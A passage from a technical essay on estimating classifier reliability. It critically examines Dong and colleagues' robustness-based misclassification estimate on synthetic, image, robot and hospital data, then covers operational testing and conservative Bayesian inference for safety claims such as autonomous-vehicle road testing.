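The last step combines the weights and error rates:

E[pmi] = Σ E[Opᵢ] · E[λᵢ]

V[pmi] = Σ (E[λᵢ]² · V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² · V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] · V[Opᵢ])

The first term in the variance comes from doubt about how often the component will meet the cell, and the second from doubt about the cell's error rate. The third is usually tiny. Dong and colleagues then treat the pmi as approximately normally distributed, which gives:

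upper bound = E[pmi] + z · √V[pmi]

The multiplier z is 1.645 if the required confidence is 95 per cent and 1.96 if it is 97.5 per cent. The template's claim about the pmi is met if the upper bound is no higher than the bound required by the hazard analysis.

Suppose testers drew 1,000 inputs from each of the four cells, and each weight has a standard deviation equal to a tenth of its value. The formula gives a variance of about 0.0000021 and a standard deviation of 0.00145. The upper bound with 97.5 per cent confidence is then 0.0126 + 1.96 × 0.00145, or about 0.0154. Nearly half of the variance comes from uncertainty about the weight of cell D, which could be reduced by more data on how often the van encounters the signs in that cell, but not by more robustness tests.

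If the true label of cell D were "stop", the pmi of 0.0426 would be far above this upper bound. The formula accounts for uncertainty in the weights and rates but not in the labels, so the stated 97.5 per cent holds only if all the assumptions are true.

Assumption 6 is that the errors in the estimated weights and rates are all independent. This cannot be strictly true, because the weights must add up to 1, so an overestimate in one cell means an underestimate elsewhere. Neighbouring cells also share the same bumps in the density estimate, so if one weight is too low, those around it probably are too.

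Suppose a classifier makes all its errors in 300 neighbouring cells, each of which contributes 0.000015 to a pmi of 0.0045. If each cell's weight may be off by 10 per cent independently, the errors in the weights mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the pmi is about 0.000026. If the weights are all off in the same direction, the standard deviation is 0.00045, about 17 times larger. Ignoring dependence between the errors in the weights can therefore make the upper bound on the pmi much too tight.

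*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* acknowledges that its independence assumption is hard to justify in practice and is made mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. It adds that other reliability models that divide inputs into parts often make the same assumption, and that a Bayesian method could relax it by modelling the uncertain quantities jointly. A simpler precaution is to bootstrap the whole calculation, recomputing the pmi from each resampled dataset so that errors in neighbouring weights vary together.

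A seventh assumption, about which source of uncertainty dominates, is needed only when there are too many cells to test every one, as with images.

### A two-dimensional example

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the four steps on a problem posed by Siemens, in which the classifier must correctly label points in a unit square. For such problems, the published code, TACPSLab's *ReAsDL*, uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The method needs only the classifier's answers, so it works for random forests as well as neural networks.

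The closest points with different labels are 0.004013 apart. Dong and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid. Cells this small keep points with different labels separate if they measured distance as the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps. If they measured it in a straight line, two such points could share a cell, because its diagonal is about 0.0057.

The average error rate over the 62,500 cells is 0.002982. Weighting the cells by the estimated profile gives a pmi of 0.004891. Dong and colleagues explain that this is higher because most errors occur near the middle of the square, where the true label changes and inputs are most common. They give an upper bound of 0.004899 with 97.5 per cent confidence.

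The paper reports two more synthetic datasets, one with sparse training data and one with dense data. The last two columns of the table are recalculated from its printed figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Dataset | Error on held-out test data | Estimated pmi | Printed variance | Stated upper bound | Upper bound using the square root of the variance | Test error ÷ estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
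| Siemens | 0.0180 | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 3.7 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 9.7 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 1.5 |

#### The missing square root

The stated upper bounds do not follow from the printed variances. The formula multiplies 1.96 by the square root of the variance. For the Siemens data, this is 1.96 × 0.002, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0088. Using the variance itself gives the stated 0.004899. The other two datasets show the same pattern, allowing for rounding. Either the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations and the stated bounds are correct, or the bounds are wrong.

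The column seems to be mislabelled, because its values look too large to be variances. In the earlier example of 300 cells, suppose each cell's contribution to the pmi had a standard deviation equal to its full value, 0.000015. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be only 0.00026. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, nearly eight times as much. The formula seems unlikely to produce so much uncertainty from 62,500 small cells, unless a few of them received a very large share of the demands. A standard deviation of 0.000004 is easier to explain, because it requires errors of only about 1 per cent in each cell.

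This reading makes the arithmetic work but makes the result less believable. The upper bound would be only 0.16 per cent above the estimate, and that precision depends on errors cancelling out across thousands of cells under Assumption 6. An assessor should check for dependence between cells before accepting such a narrow margin.

#### An upper bound below the test error

On the Siemens data, the classifier got 1.8 per cent of held-out test points wrong. Both versions of the upper bound are well below this error rate, and the gap is wider on the sparse dataset.

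Dong and colleagues take the low average error rate of the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, and describe their estimate as a middle point between that average and the test error. But the test error and the estimated pmi should measure the same thing. Under Assumption 2, the data are a random sample from the operational profile, so if the held-out points come from the same source, the proportion the classifier gets wrong directly estimates the pmi. A robust classifier should also have a low test error.

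Chance might explain the gap for the Siemens data if the test was small. If the test used 500 points, an error rate of 1.8 per cent would mean nine mistakes. A classifier with a true pmi of 0.0088 would make at least nine mistakes in about 4 per cent of such tests, and one with a pmi of 0.0049 in about 0.1 per cent. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap on the sparse dataset. Even on a test of 100 points, a classifier with a pmi of 0.0156 would make eight or more mistakes less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

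The vote in empty cells could explain all three gaps. Most of the 62,500 cells must be empty unless the dataset is very large, since 10,000 data points would leave at least 52,500 empty. The classifier is least likely to err in cells that contain training points, because it learned from those points. On the Siemens data, it misclassified only 0.05 per cent of its training data. Most of its errors therefore probably fall in empty cells, where the vote can hide them.

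Suppose the true label changes along a vertical line at 0.500, but the classifier changes its answer at 0.532. It is then wrong everywhere in a strip eight cells wide and 250 cells high. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, it misclassifies 3.2 per cent of them. But if every cell in the strip is empty, the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout each one, the vote returns that answer as the true label, and the estimated pmi is zero. On the Siemens data, a strip about three cells wide would account for the difference between the estimate and the test error.

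The pattern across the datasets fits this explanation. Sparse data leave more cells empty and allow the classifier to misplace the boundary further. The test error is almost ten times the estimate with sparse data, but only 1.5 times with dense data.

A poorly estimated profile is another possible cause, since too wide a bandwidth would give too little weight to an area where inputs are common and the classifier often errs. For this to explain the test error on the Siemens data, inputs would have to be about six times as common in the areas with errors as in the square as a whole, but the estimated profile makes them only 1.6 times as common. The explanation does not fit the sparse dataset, because inputs would have to be ten times as common in the areas with errors, and Dong and colleagues describe that dataset's profile as relatively flat.

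The printed results do not show whether the vote has hidden real errors, but an assessor could check. For each held-out point that the classifier got wrong, the assessor would look up the label that the model assigned to the point's cell. If that label matches the classifier's wrong answer, the vote has hidden a real error. Until someone does this check, an assessor should use the test error, which is the more cautious figure. If the required bound is 0.01, the classifier for the Siemens data passes on either version of the upper bound but fails on its test error.

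## Results of the robustness-based estimate on images, robots and a hospital tool

The estimate on the Siemens data required testing every cell, which is impossible for images because the number of cells multiplies with every pixel. Dong and colleagues therefore replaced the grid with a sample of regions around real images. In 2022 they reported results for two public image collections, two robots and a hospital tool.

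### Regions around collected images

The method first compresses the images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds the image from the list. The list should keep the features that decide the label, such as the shape of a stroke, and drop pixel-level detail. It has eight numbers for MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The assessor then estimates the operational profile in the compressed space, which has few enough dimensions to make kernel density estimation feasible. Each image gets a weight, wᵢ, from the estimated density at its position.

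The second network then decodes each list into a "clean" picture. The region around it contains every image whose pixels each differ from the clean picture's by at most a set radius. The radius must be smaller than r so that regions with different labels cannot overlap. For images, r is half the smallest distance between two images with different labels. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, r is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, and Dong and colleagues chose radii of 0.3 and 0.1.

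Every region surrounds a labelled image, so the method no longer needs the troublesome vote in empty cells. But the calculation excludes everything outside the regions. If the van's developers collected no images of snow-covered signs, no region represents such a sign. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the list of regions may be biased, and suggest checking it and rebuilding it if necessary.

In the underwater robot's images, decoding keeps the essential features of each object but blurs the background. If a cluttered background causes a classifier to make mistakes, a test on the decoded images could miss the fault.

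### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Errors within a region can be too rare for simple random sampling to find. For the image experiments, Dong and colleagues used an estimator that breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones, from *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018).

The method needs a measure of how close the classifier is to an error. A classifier computes a score for each label and chooses the highest. The margin is the best score among the wrong labels minus the score of the true label, so it is negative for a correct answer and reaches zero at an error. With 1,000 samples per round, the procedure is:

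1. Draw 1,000 random images from the region and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level that the highest tenth of the margins reach, and record the fraction 0.1.
3. Discard the other 900 images and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Move each copy by several small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or takes the margin below the level. (This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm.)
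5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with higher levels. When at least a tenth of the images have margins of zero or more, record their fraction and stop.
6. Multiply the recorded fractions.

If five rounds each give 0.1 and the last gives 0.4, the estimated error rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.4 = 0.000004. With 20 moves per copy, this estimate takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier. Simple random sampling would need about 25 million runs to find 100 errors.

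If a region contains no errors, the levels may never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen threshold, and return an estimated error rate of zero. A cautious assessor would use the threshold instead, since the true rate could be just below it.

For one MNIST image and a normally trained classifier, Dong and colleagues report an error rate of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ within the region. The chance that someone mislabelled the image is far greater, so this figure only means that random noise of this kind is not a practical concern for that image.

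### The weighted average and Assumption 7

The assessor can afford to test only k regions, chosen at random from the list. Their error rates, λᵢ, go into a weighted average:

E[pmi] = Σ wᵢλᵢ / Σ wᵢ

V[pmi] = (1 / (k − 1)) · (Σ wᵢλᵢ² / Σ wᵢ − E[pmi]²)

The upper bound follows from the mean and variance as before. The variance covers only the uncertainty from sampling the regions, not errors in the weights or in the individual λᵢ. Dong and colleagues justify this omission with Assumption 7, under which the choice of the k regions is the main source of uncertainty and the other two sources are negligible.

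They defend the assumption for cases where both estimators are fairly reliable and k is much smaller than the number of regions on the list. Their MNIST experiment fails the second condition because k is 70,000, the size of the whole collection. With a sample that large, little sampling uncertainty remains, and the errors of the individual estimators matter more. A badly chosen bandwidth distorts the weights just as much at k = 70,000 as at k = 100. Multilevel splitting also has variance, which *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) examines mathematically.

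The variance formula also divides by k − 1 no matter how uneven the weights are. If 700 of 70,000 regions carried nearly all the weight, the estimate would be about as uncertain as one from 700 regions, so the formula would give a standard deviation about ten times too small.

### Results for digits and photographs

Dong and colleagues trained two classifiers on each collection, one with normal training and one with adversarial training. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each training image to make the classifier more likely to misclassify it, and the classifier learns from the altered images.

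| Classifier | Regions sampled | Estimated pmi | Error on training images | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 70,000 | 0.000474 | 0.0051 | 0.0235 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 70,000 | 0.000177 | 0.0173 | 0.0212 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 25,000 | 0.3152 | 0.0190 | 0.0854 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 25,000 | 0.0968 | 0.0013 | 0.1628 |

Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and Dong and colleagues conclude that it made the classifiers more reliable. But the estimates are hard to reconcile with the test errors. On MNIST, the estimates for the two classifiers are 50 and 120 times lower than their test errors. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained classifier's estimate is nearly four times its test error, while the adversarially trained classifier's estimate is well below its test error. The method's weights,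 use of training images and amount of noise can explain most of these differences.

### Counting the profile twice

On MNIST, Dong and colleagues report that the unweighted average of the error rates for the normally trained classifier is higher than its test error of 0.0235. The weights therefore reduce the estimate at least 50-fold. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to a very uneven operational profile.

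The weights in the formula are probably wrong, though this criticism is not in the paper. Under Assumption 2, the collected images are a random sample from the operational profile. If so, common kinds of image already appear more often on the list of regions, and giving them larger weights as well counts the profile twice.

Suppose the compressed space has two halves of equal size. Half A receives 90 per cent of demands and has an error rate of 0.001, while half B receives 10 per cent and has an error rate of 0.05. The true pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. A random sample of 1,000 images has about 900 in A and 100 in B, so a plain average of their error rates also gives 0.0059. But the density in A is nine times that in B, so the weighted formula gives:

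(900 × 9 × 0.001 + 100 × 1 × 0.05) / (900 × 9 + 100 × 1) = 0.0016

This is less than a third of the true value. In general, if λ(x) is the error rate around image x, the plain average approaches ∫ λ(x) · Op(x) dx as the sample grows, while the weighted average approaches ∫ λ(x) · Op(x)² dx / ∫ Op(x)² dx. The weighted average can be too high or too low, but it will usually underestimate the pmi because classifiers tend to do worst on unusual images.

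The grid method does not have this problem because it lists every cell once, however common its inputs are. With regions around images, the correct weight is the density in use divided by the density in the collection. If snowy signs make up 20 per cent of the collected images but 1 per cent of demands, each snowy image should have a weight of one-twentieth. If the collection matches the profile, all the weights should be equal. Weights based only on the collection's density are wrong in both cases.

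If Assumption 2 holds for MNIST, the unweighted estimate, which is above 0.0235, is therefore the better one for the normally trained classifier. The correction matters much less for CIFAR-10, where the estimated profile is flatter and the weighted and unweighted results are closer.

### Training images and the choice of radius

A classifier makes fewer errors around images it was trained on. Training images make up six-sevenths of MNIST and five-sixths of CIFAR-10. In *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 229 trained models, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier did 11.2 percentage points better around training images than around test images under uniform random noise of radius 0.1. If Dong and colleagues' classifier had the same gap, and five-sixths of its regions surrounded training images, an estimate from test images alone would be about 0.19 instead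 of 0.0968.

The benchmark's adversarially trained classifier labels 83.83 per cent of test images correctly, and those images keep the right label under 96.59 per cent of the random changes. As a direct check, multiplying the two gives 81 per cent correct, or an error rate of 0.19. The close agreement with the other calculation is partly luck, because the networks differ, but both suggest that the estimate of 0.0968 is much too low for new images.

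Applying the same multiplication to other results in the benchmark gives the error rates below. These rates count every noisy version of an originally misclassified image as an error.

| Training of the CIFAR-10 classifier | No noise | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.2% | 7.4% | 27.7% | 41.5% |
| With random noise | 5.8% | 6.7% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.2% | 16.5% | 17.9% | 19.0% |

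The adversarially trained classifier is the best of the three at a radius of 0.1 and the worst at 0.03, so an assessor could change which classifier ranks first by choosing a different radius. In a grid, cell size does not affect the true sum, because the cells cover the whole space and their weights reflect real use. A region around an image, by contrast, adds noise to the image, and a larger radius adds more.

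Dong and colleagues set the radius by how far apart the labels are, which does not depend on how much noise a camera produces. For the van, the radius should come from measurements of the camera. In the survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) likewise recommends deriving it from the system's specification as well as from what is known about the labels. Until an assessor does this, the CIFAR-10 estimates describe performance under heavy artificial noise. If the next image comes from the same source as the test images, the test error is a more direct estimate of the pmi.

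### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

The simulated underwater vehicle from the earlier fault tree recognises six objects, including a pipe, a gas canister and its docking cage. Dong and colleagues compressed each of its images from 196,608 values to eight and used a radius of 0.06. Adversarial training lowered the estimated pmi, as on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also lowered the detector's mean average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85, and its average precision for the docking cage from 0.91 to 0.71. An operator who cares most about safe docking might reasonably prefer the normally trained detector.

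The ground robot was a physical vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced its detector's mean average precision from about 0.98 to 0.81, and the pmi estimates indicated worse reliability. Dong and colleagues explain that the detector's gain in robustness did not make up for its loss of generalisation. The benchmark results follow the same pattern at small radii, where the adversarially trained classifier's extra errors on clean images outweigh its resistance to noise.

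The average hides large differences between signs. On test images, the detector's average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs and to 0.79 for stop signs, but barely changed for crossing signs. A single pmi would hide these differences too, so a safety case should estimate the rate of each dangerous error separately.

Neither study tests whether the estimated pmi predicts failures. That would require running each robot on many new, independent objects and comparing its error rate with the estimate.

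### CORONET

CORONET helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. Dong and colleagues describe the model as a decision tree with 11 inputs and three possible outputs. They estimated its pmi at several radii and compared the results with an estimate from a simple random sample of 100,000 inputs. The estimates agreed, and Dong and colleagues' method found rare errors more easily when the radius was tiny.

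The comparison is useful evidence that the sampling method's arithmetic is correct. It can't confirm very low error rates, because even 100,000 samples without an error would give 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.00003. Agreement between two ways of sampling altered inputs also doesn't show that the labels are right. A small change in a patient's measurements can alter the right decision when the patient is close to the threshold for admission, and only clinical judgement or patient outcomes could settle such cases.

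The estimated pmi also rose with the radius, which Dong and colleagues consider intuitive because larger disturbances cause more uncertainty. But for a given classifier and profile, the pmi has only one value. An estimate that depends on the radius measures the chance of an error after a disturbance of that size, and someone must still find out how large the disturbances in hospital data are.

### Comparison with required bounds

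The earlier examples required bounds of one in 1,000 for the van and one in 10,000 for the underwater vehicle. The printed estimates for both MNIST classifiers meet the van's bound but not the underwater vehicle's. Without the weights, the estimate for the normally trained MNIST classifier is more than 23 times the van's bound. The better of the two CIFAR-10 estimates, 0.0968, is about 97 times that bound.

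These comparisons are slightly unfair because the experiments used small networks to demonstrate a method, and current classifiers can do much better on the same images. The estimates also include all errors, not just the dangerous ones that matter for a safety claim. Even so, a classifier with the CIFAR-10 network's test error of 0.0854 would meet a bound of one in 1,000 only if at most about one in 85 of its errors were dangerous.

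### Better estimators since 2022

Zhao's survey lists 15 papers since 2019 on estimating robustness as a probability. Some speed up multilevel splitting, and one uses the network's gradients, which indicate the pixel changes that would push it towards an error. Others take simple random samples and use mathematical inequalities to put confidence limits on the error rate, including for rotated or shifted images. An assessor can substitute any suitable method for the one in the 2022 experiments, because Dong and colleagues designed that part to be replaceable. These methods reduce or quantify errors that Assumption 7 neglects, but they do not correct the weights or choose the radius. The open problems in Zhao's survey include comparing the estimators on standard tasks and carrying their uncertainty up to claims about whole systems.

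In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also address Assumption 5, that inputs are spread evenly within a region. They train a small network to find a harmful noise distribution within a set radius. On CIFAR-10 images that a classifier had labelled correctly, with a radius of about 0.06, uniform noise caused errors 2.8 per cent of the time and the learned noise 23.7 per cent. Deliberate attacks could fool the classifier on almost every image. An assessor who doesn't know the real noise distribution would therefore be unwise to rely on the 2.8 per cent figure.

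The learned noise is not guaranteed to be the worst possible. In theory, letting the noise depend on the image cannot make it less harmful, because the network could always ignore the image. But in one comparison, noise that depended on the image caused errors 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.8 per cent for noise that did not. The search for image-dependent noise must therefore have missed noise that was more harmful. An assessor could run several searches and use the highest error rate, but that rate would still not be an upper bound.

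Images unlike any in the collection need a different method. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) uses a tool called SafeML to compare the colours of a new image with those of training images that have the predicted label. SafeML flagged misclassified images as unfamiliar, including one that was very dark and partly hidden. A safety argument that relied on such a monitor would also need to include how often the monitor misses errors and flags correct answers.

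Image changes that real equipment produces can reduce robustness far more than pixel noise does. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tested classifiers on images of bowel tissue in nine classes. One classifier labelled 90.68 per cent of clean images correctly, but its robustness score was only 66.03 per cent under defocus and 40.20 per cent under motion blur. A larger network was slightly more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.74 per cent under motion blur.

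An assessor would need to know how often each fault occurs and how severe it is to turn these scores into a pmi. If the score is the share of originally correct answers that stay correct, and one image in 100 had blur like that in the test, blur alone would add about five errors per 1,000 images, which is five times the van's entire allowance.

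## Evidence from operational testing

Operational testing is the most direct way to estimate a pmi. Testers give the finished classifier inputs like those it will receive in use and count its dangerous errors. They freeze the classifier, draw each demand at random from the operational profile, and judge every answer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) calls the judge an oracle and warns that a test profile unlike the real one can bias the estimate. For the van, the oracle is the person who checks the true label of each birth frame.

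Operational testing needs no cells, no radius and no assumptions about nearby images. Its main drawback is the number of demands it takes.

### The classical test length

If the pfd is p and the demands are independent, a classifier passes n of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that a classifier exactly at the required bound would have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

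(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a bound of one in 10,000, this is −2.995732 / −0.000100005 = 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 demands without a failure. The van's bound of one in 1,000 needs 2,995. The number of failure-free demands is approximately 3/p, where p is the bound. If the test allows one failure, the bound of one in 10,000 needs about 47,400 demands.

This is the rule for clean runs from the earlier examples. Its "95 per cent" means that a classifier worse than the bound would pass at most one time in 20, not that a classifier that passes has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bound. If 990 of 1,000 classifiers are just worse than the bound and the other ten are almost perfect, about 50 of the bad ones will pass along with the ten good ones, so most of those that pass will be bad. To say how likely a particular classifier is to meet the bound, an assessor also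 needs to know something about it before the test.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Showing that the probability of failure per demand is below one in a billion would take about three billion demands without a failure. At one demand per second, the test would last 95 years. Running many copies of the classifier at once would shorten the test, but testers would still have to supply three billion independent, realistic inputs and judge every answer.

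Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that some safety-critical software must be so reliable that failure-free testing alone could never give enough confidence in it (summarised in Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Littlewood and Strigini called such requirements "ultra-high reliability".

Bayesian statistics does not remove the limit. Take an assessor who starts by treating every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean demands, the probability that the next m will also be clean is:

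(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 30,000 failure-free demands, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be failure-free is therefore only about one half. To be 95 per cent sure of the next 30,000, this assessor would need about 570,000 failure-free tests. Stronger prior beliefs would reduce that number, but most of the confidence would then come from those beliefs, and somebody would have to justify them.

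Testing can easily demonstrate the van's bound. The underwater vehicle's bound of one in 10,000 is harder to demonstrate, but feasible if images are cheap to collect and label. If the safety argument took no credit for the underwater vehicle's distance guard, the bound would be one in a million, and the test would need about three million independent objects.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

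In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor begins with a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible range of the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The assessor then uses test results to update the prior to a posterior distribution. Few assessors can defend a complete prior, so many choose one that is standard or mathematically convenient. That does little harm when data are plentiful, but with few failures or none, the posterior can depend heavily on details of the prior that nobody had evidence for.

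Conservative Bayesian inference asks only for what the assessor can justify. Infinitely many priors usually fit such a limited statement, and a theorem identifies the one that leads to the worst conclusion. In their framework for neural networks, Zhao and colleagues list four kinds of statement that the method accepts, alone or in combination:

| What the assessor states before the test | In symbols |
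|---|---|
| The average pfd is no worse than m | E[pfd] ≤ m |
| The pfd is at most ε, with confidence θ | Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ |
| The software never fails, with confidence θ | Pr(pfd = 0) = θ |
| The chance of passing n tests is at least γ | E[(1 − pfd)ⁿ] ≥ γ |

The conclusion can be an expected pfd, a confidence that the pfd is within a bound, or the probability of no failure in the next t demands. Researchers have proved theorems for only some pairings of statement and conclusion. The statement that the software never fails suits a simple shutdown system better than a classifier, since even the best possible sign classifier would misread some badly faded signs.

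### Finding the worst prior

The template's claim is a confidence in a bound, and the natural prior statement for it is the one with ε and θ. Suppose the required bound is p, the assessor has confidence θ that the pfd is at most ε, and ε is smaller than p. The classifier then passes n demands without a failure. By Bayes' rule:

confidence that pfd ≤ p = G / (G + B)

G is the sum of prior probability × (1 − pfd)ⁿ over all values of the pfd up to p. B is the same sum over values above p. The worst prior minimizes G and maximizes B.

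1. A probability of θ must lie somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean run is least likely when the pfd is high, so this probability does least for G at ε itself.
2. The remaining 1 − θ can lie anywhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would add to G, so the worst prior puts all of it above p.
3. Above p, a clean run is most likely when the pfd is as low as possible. The 1 − θ therefore does most for B just above p.

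The result is:

worst-case confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose θ is 0.9, ε is 0.00001, p is 0.0001, and the classifier completes 10,000 demands without failure. A classifier with failure probability ε would pass this test with probability 0.9048, and one with failure probability p would pass with probability 0.3679. The confidence is therefore 0.8144 / (0.8144 + 0.0368), or about 0.957. The classical rule needs almost three times as many failure-free demands to reach 95 per cent confidence. If θ is only 0.5, the same test gives a confidence of about 0.71.

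The table shows how many clean demands bring the confidence in a bound of one in 10,000 to 95 per cent.

| ε | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8,300 | 32,700 | 57,100 |
| 0.00005 | 14,900 | 58,900 | 102,800 |
| 0.00009 | 74,700 | 294,400 | 514,100 |

A prior belief reduces the testing needed only when it is strong and well inside the required bound. At θ = 0.5, even the smallest ε in the table requires more testing than the classical rule.

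If ε equals p, the guaranteed confidence stays at θ however long the system runs without failure. This is because the worst-case prior puts probability θ at p and the rest just above it, and a failure-free run is almost equally likely in both cases. If p is smaller than ε, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because all of the probability θ may lie between p and ε.

#### Comparison with the published theorems

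When there are no failures, the formula agrees with the main theorem of *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019). The proof shows that for any prior the assessor might hold, some prior concentrated on three values gives the same answer. It then removes the middle value, which only helps the claim, and moves the other two to their worst positions.

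The published versions differ in two small ways. The 2019 theorem puts prior probability 1 − θ exactly at p, although a classifier with a pfd of exactly p meets the bound. The worst case is a limit that priors can approach but not reach, as the 2020 paper states. The printed formula gives zero when ε equals p, whereas the proof gives θ. The later theorems of Salako and Muhammad correct this by including the case of equality.

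#### A different question has a different worst prior

Zhao and colleagues (2020) warn against using the same worst-case prior for every purpose. With θ and ε as in the example above and 1,000 clean demands, the prior that minimises confidence in the bound gives an expected pfd of about 0.000018. Another prior that fits the same statement gives 0.000049, so an assessor who reused the first prior to get a cautious average would understate the expected pfd by a factor of nearly three.

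### One failure

The probability of seeing one failure in n demands is proportional to pfd × (1 − pfd)ⁿ⁻¹, which is zero for perfect software and tiny for nearly perfect software. Under the worst prior, θ therefore moves from ε towards zero, and the guaranteed confidence falls to zero. The assessor said only that the pfd was probably at most 0.00001. This may have meant believing that the classifier was probably perfect, and a single failure would refute that belief.

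The remedy is to set a lower limit on the pfd, which Zhao and colleagues write as p_l. If the limit is one in ten million in the example above, confidence after one failure in 10,000 demands is 2.4 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the classifier would have to complete about 76,600 demands with only that one failure, compared with 8,300 with none. Each tenfold reduction in the lower limit adds about 23,000 demands.

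The lower limit therefore needs its own evidence that the classifier's error rate cannot be smaller. Salako and Muhammad suggest using the measured error rates of the best comparable systems, such as pedestrian detectors, and estimates of the Bayes error. They advise assessors who cannot rule out smaller values to lower the limit, possibly to zero.

### Road tests of autonomous vehicles

The 2019 and 2020 papers apply this method to the probability of a fatal event per mile, treating each mile as an independent trial. Their benchmark is the 2013 rate for American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had calculated by the classical rule that a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 per cent confidence that its fatality rate is no higher than this benchmark.

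Zhao and colleagues consider a developer who aims to make a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident before road testing that the vehicle meets this goal, 69 million fatality-free miles are enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is only 10 per cent confident, it takes 476 million. They suggest that the higher confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Even so, 90 per cent confidence in a rate of about one death per nine billion miles is a strong assumption to make before any road testing.

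The required distances become very large after a fatality. The table shows the miles needed for 95 per cent confidence when θ is 0.9 and the lower limit is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Under the uniform prior, every rate is equally likely.

| Fatalities | Claimed bound per mile | Classical, as printed | Uniform prior | Conservative Bayesian inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
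| 43 | 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical column isn't comparable with the others. At the claimed bound of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, the expected number of fatalities in 243 million miles is one, so seeing one in that distance cannot give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is lower. The printed figures match an approximate test of a weaker claim, that the vehicle has a lower fatality rate than human drivers. For the bound in the table, the classical calculation gives the same 1.15 billion miles as the uniform prior. Conservative inference then requires about three times as much driving as the classical calculation after one fatality and 12 times as much after 43.

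If the vehicle that needed 69 million miles had one fatality, it would need about 1.56 billion miles in total by the same formula. Much of the increase comes from the very small lower limit.

Zhao and colleagues also fitted several statistical models to disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the software. The driverless-car company Waymo had reported 528 of them over 51 months. The best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues argue that such forecasts help to plan tests but should not support safety claims. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger and miss some real dangers, and they may become less alert as the software improves. The researchers also extend the theorem to a new city or software version. A 1 per cent doubt that the new case is at least as safe as the old one can add 19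 million miles of testing.

A single component needs much less testing. With ε at one in 10,000, θ at 0.9 and the van's bound of one in 1,000, the formula requires 830 failure-free demands, compared with 2,995 under the classical rule.

### When tests are not independent

The arguments so far assume that demands are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this. Its model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability λ (lambda) that the demand after a failure also fails. Demands are independent if λ equals the pfd, but if λ is larger, failures cluster, as they might when low sun blinds a camera for several signs in a row.

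At the extreme, where λ is 1, every test after a failure also fails. Since the overall failure rate stays the same, every test after an initial success must also succeed. A classifier with a pfd of one in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999, so a long run without failures is practically no evidence that its pfd is lower. In practice, the tester may have encountered only easy conditions.

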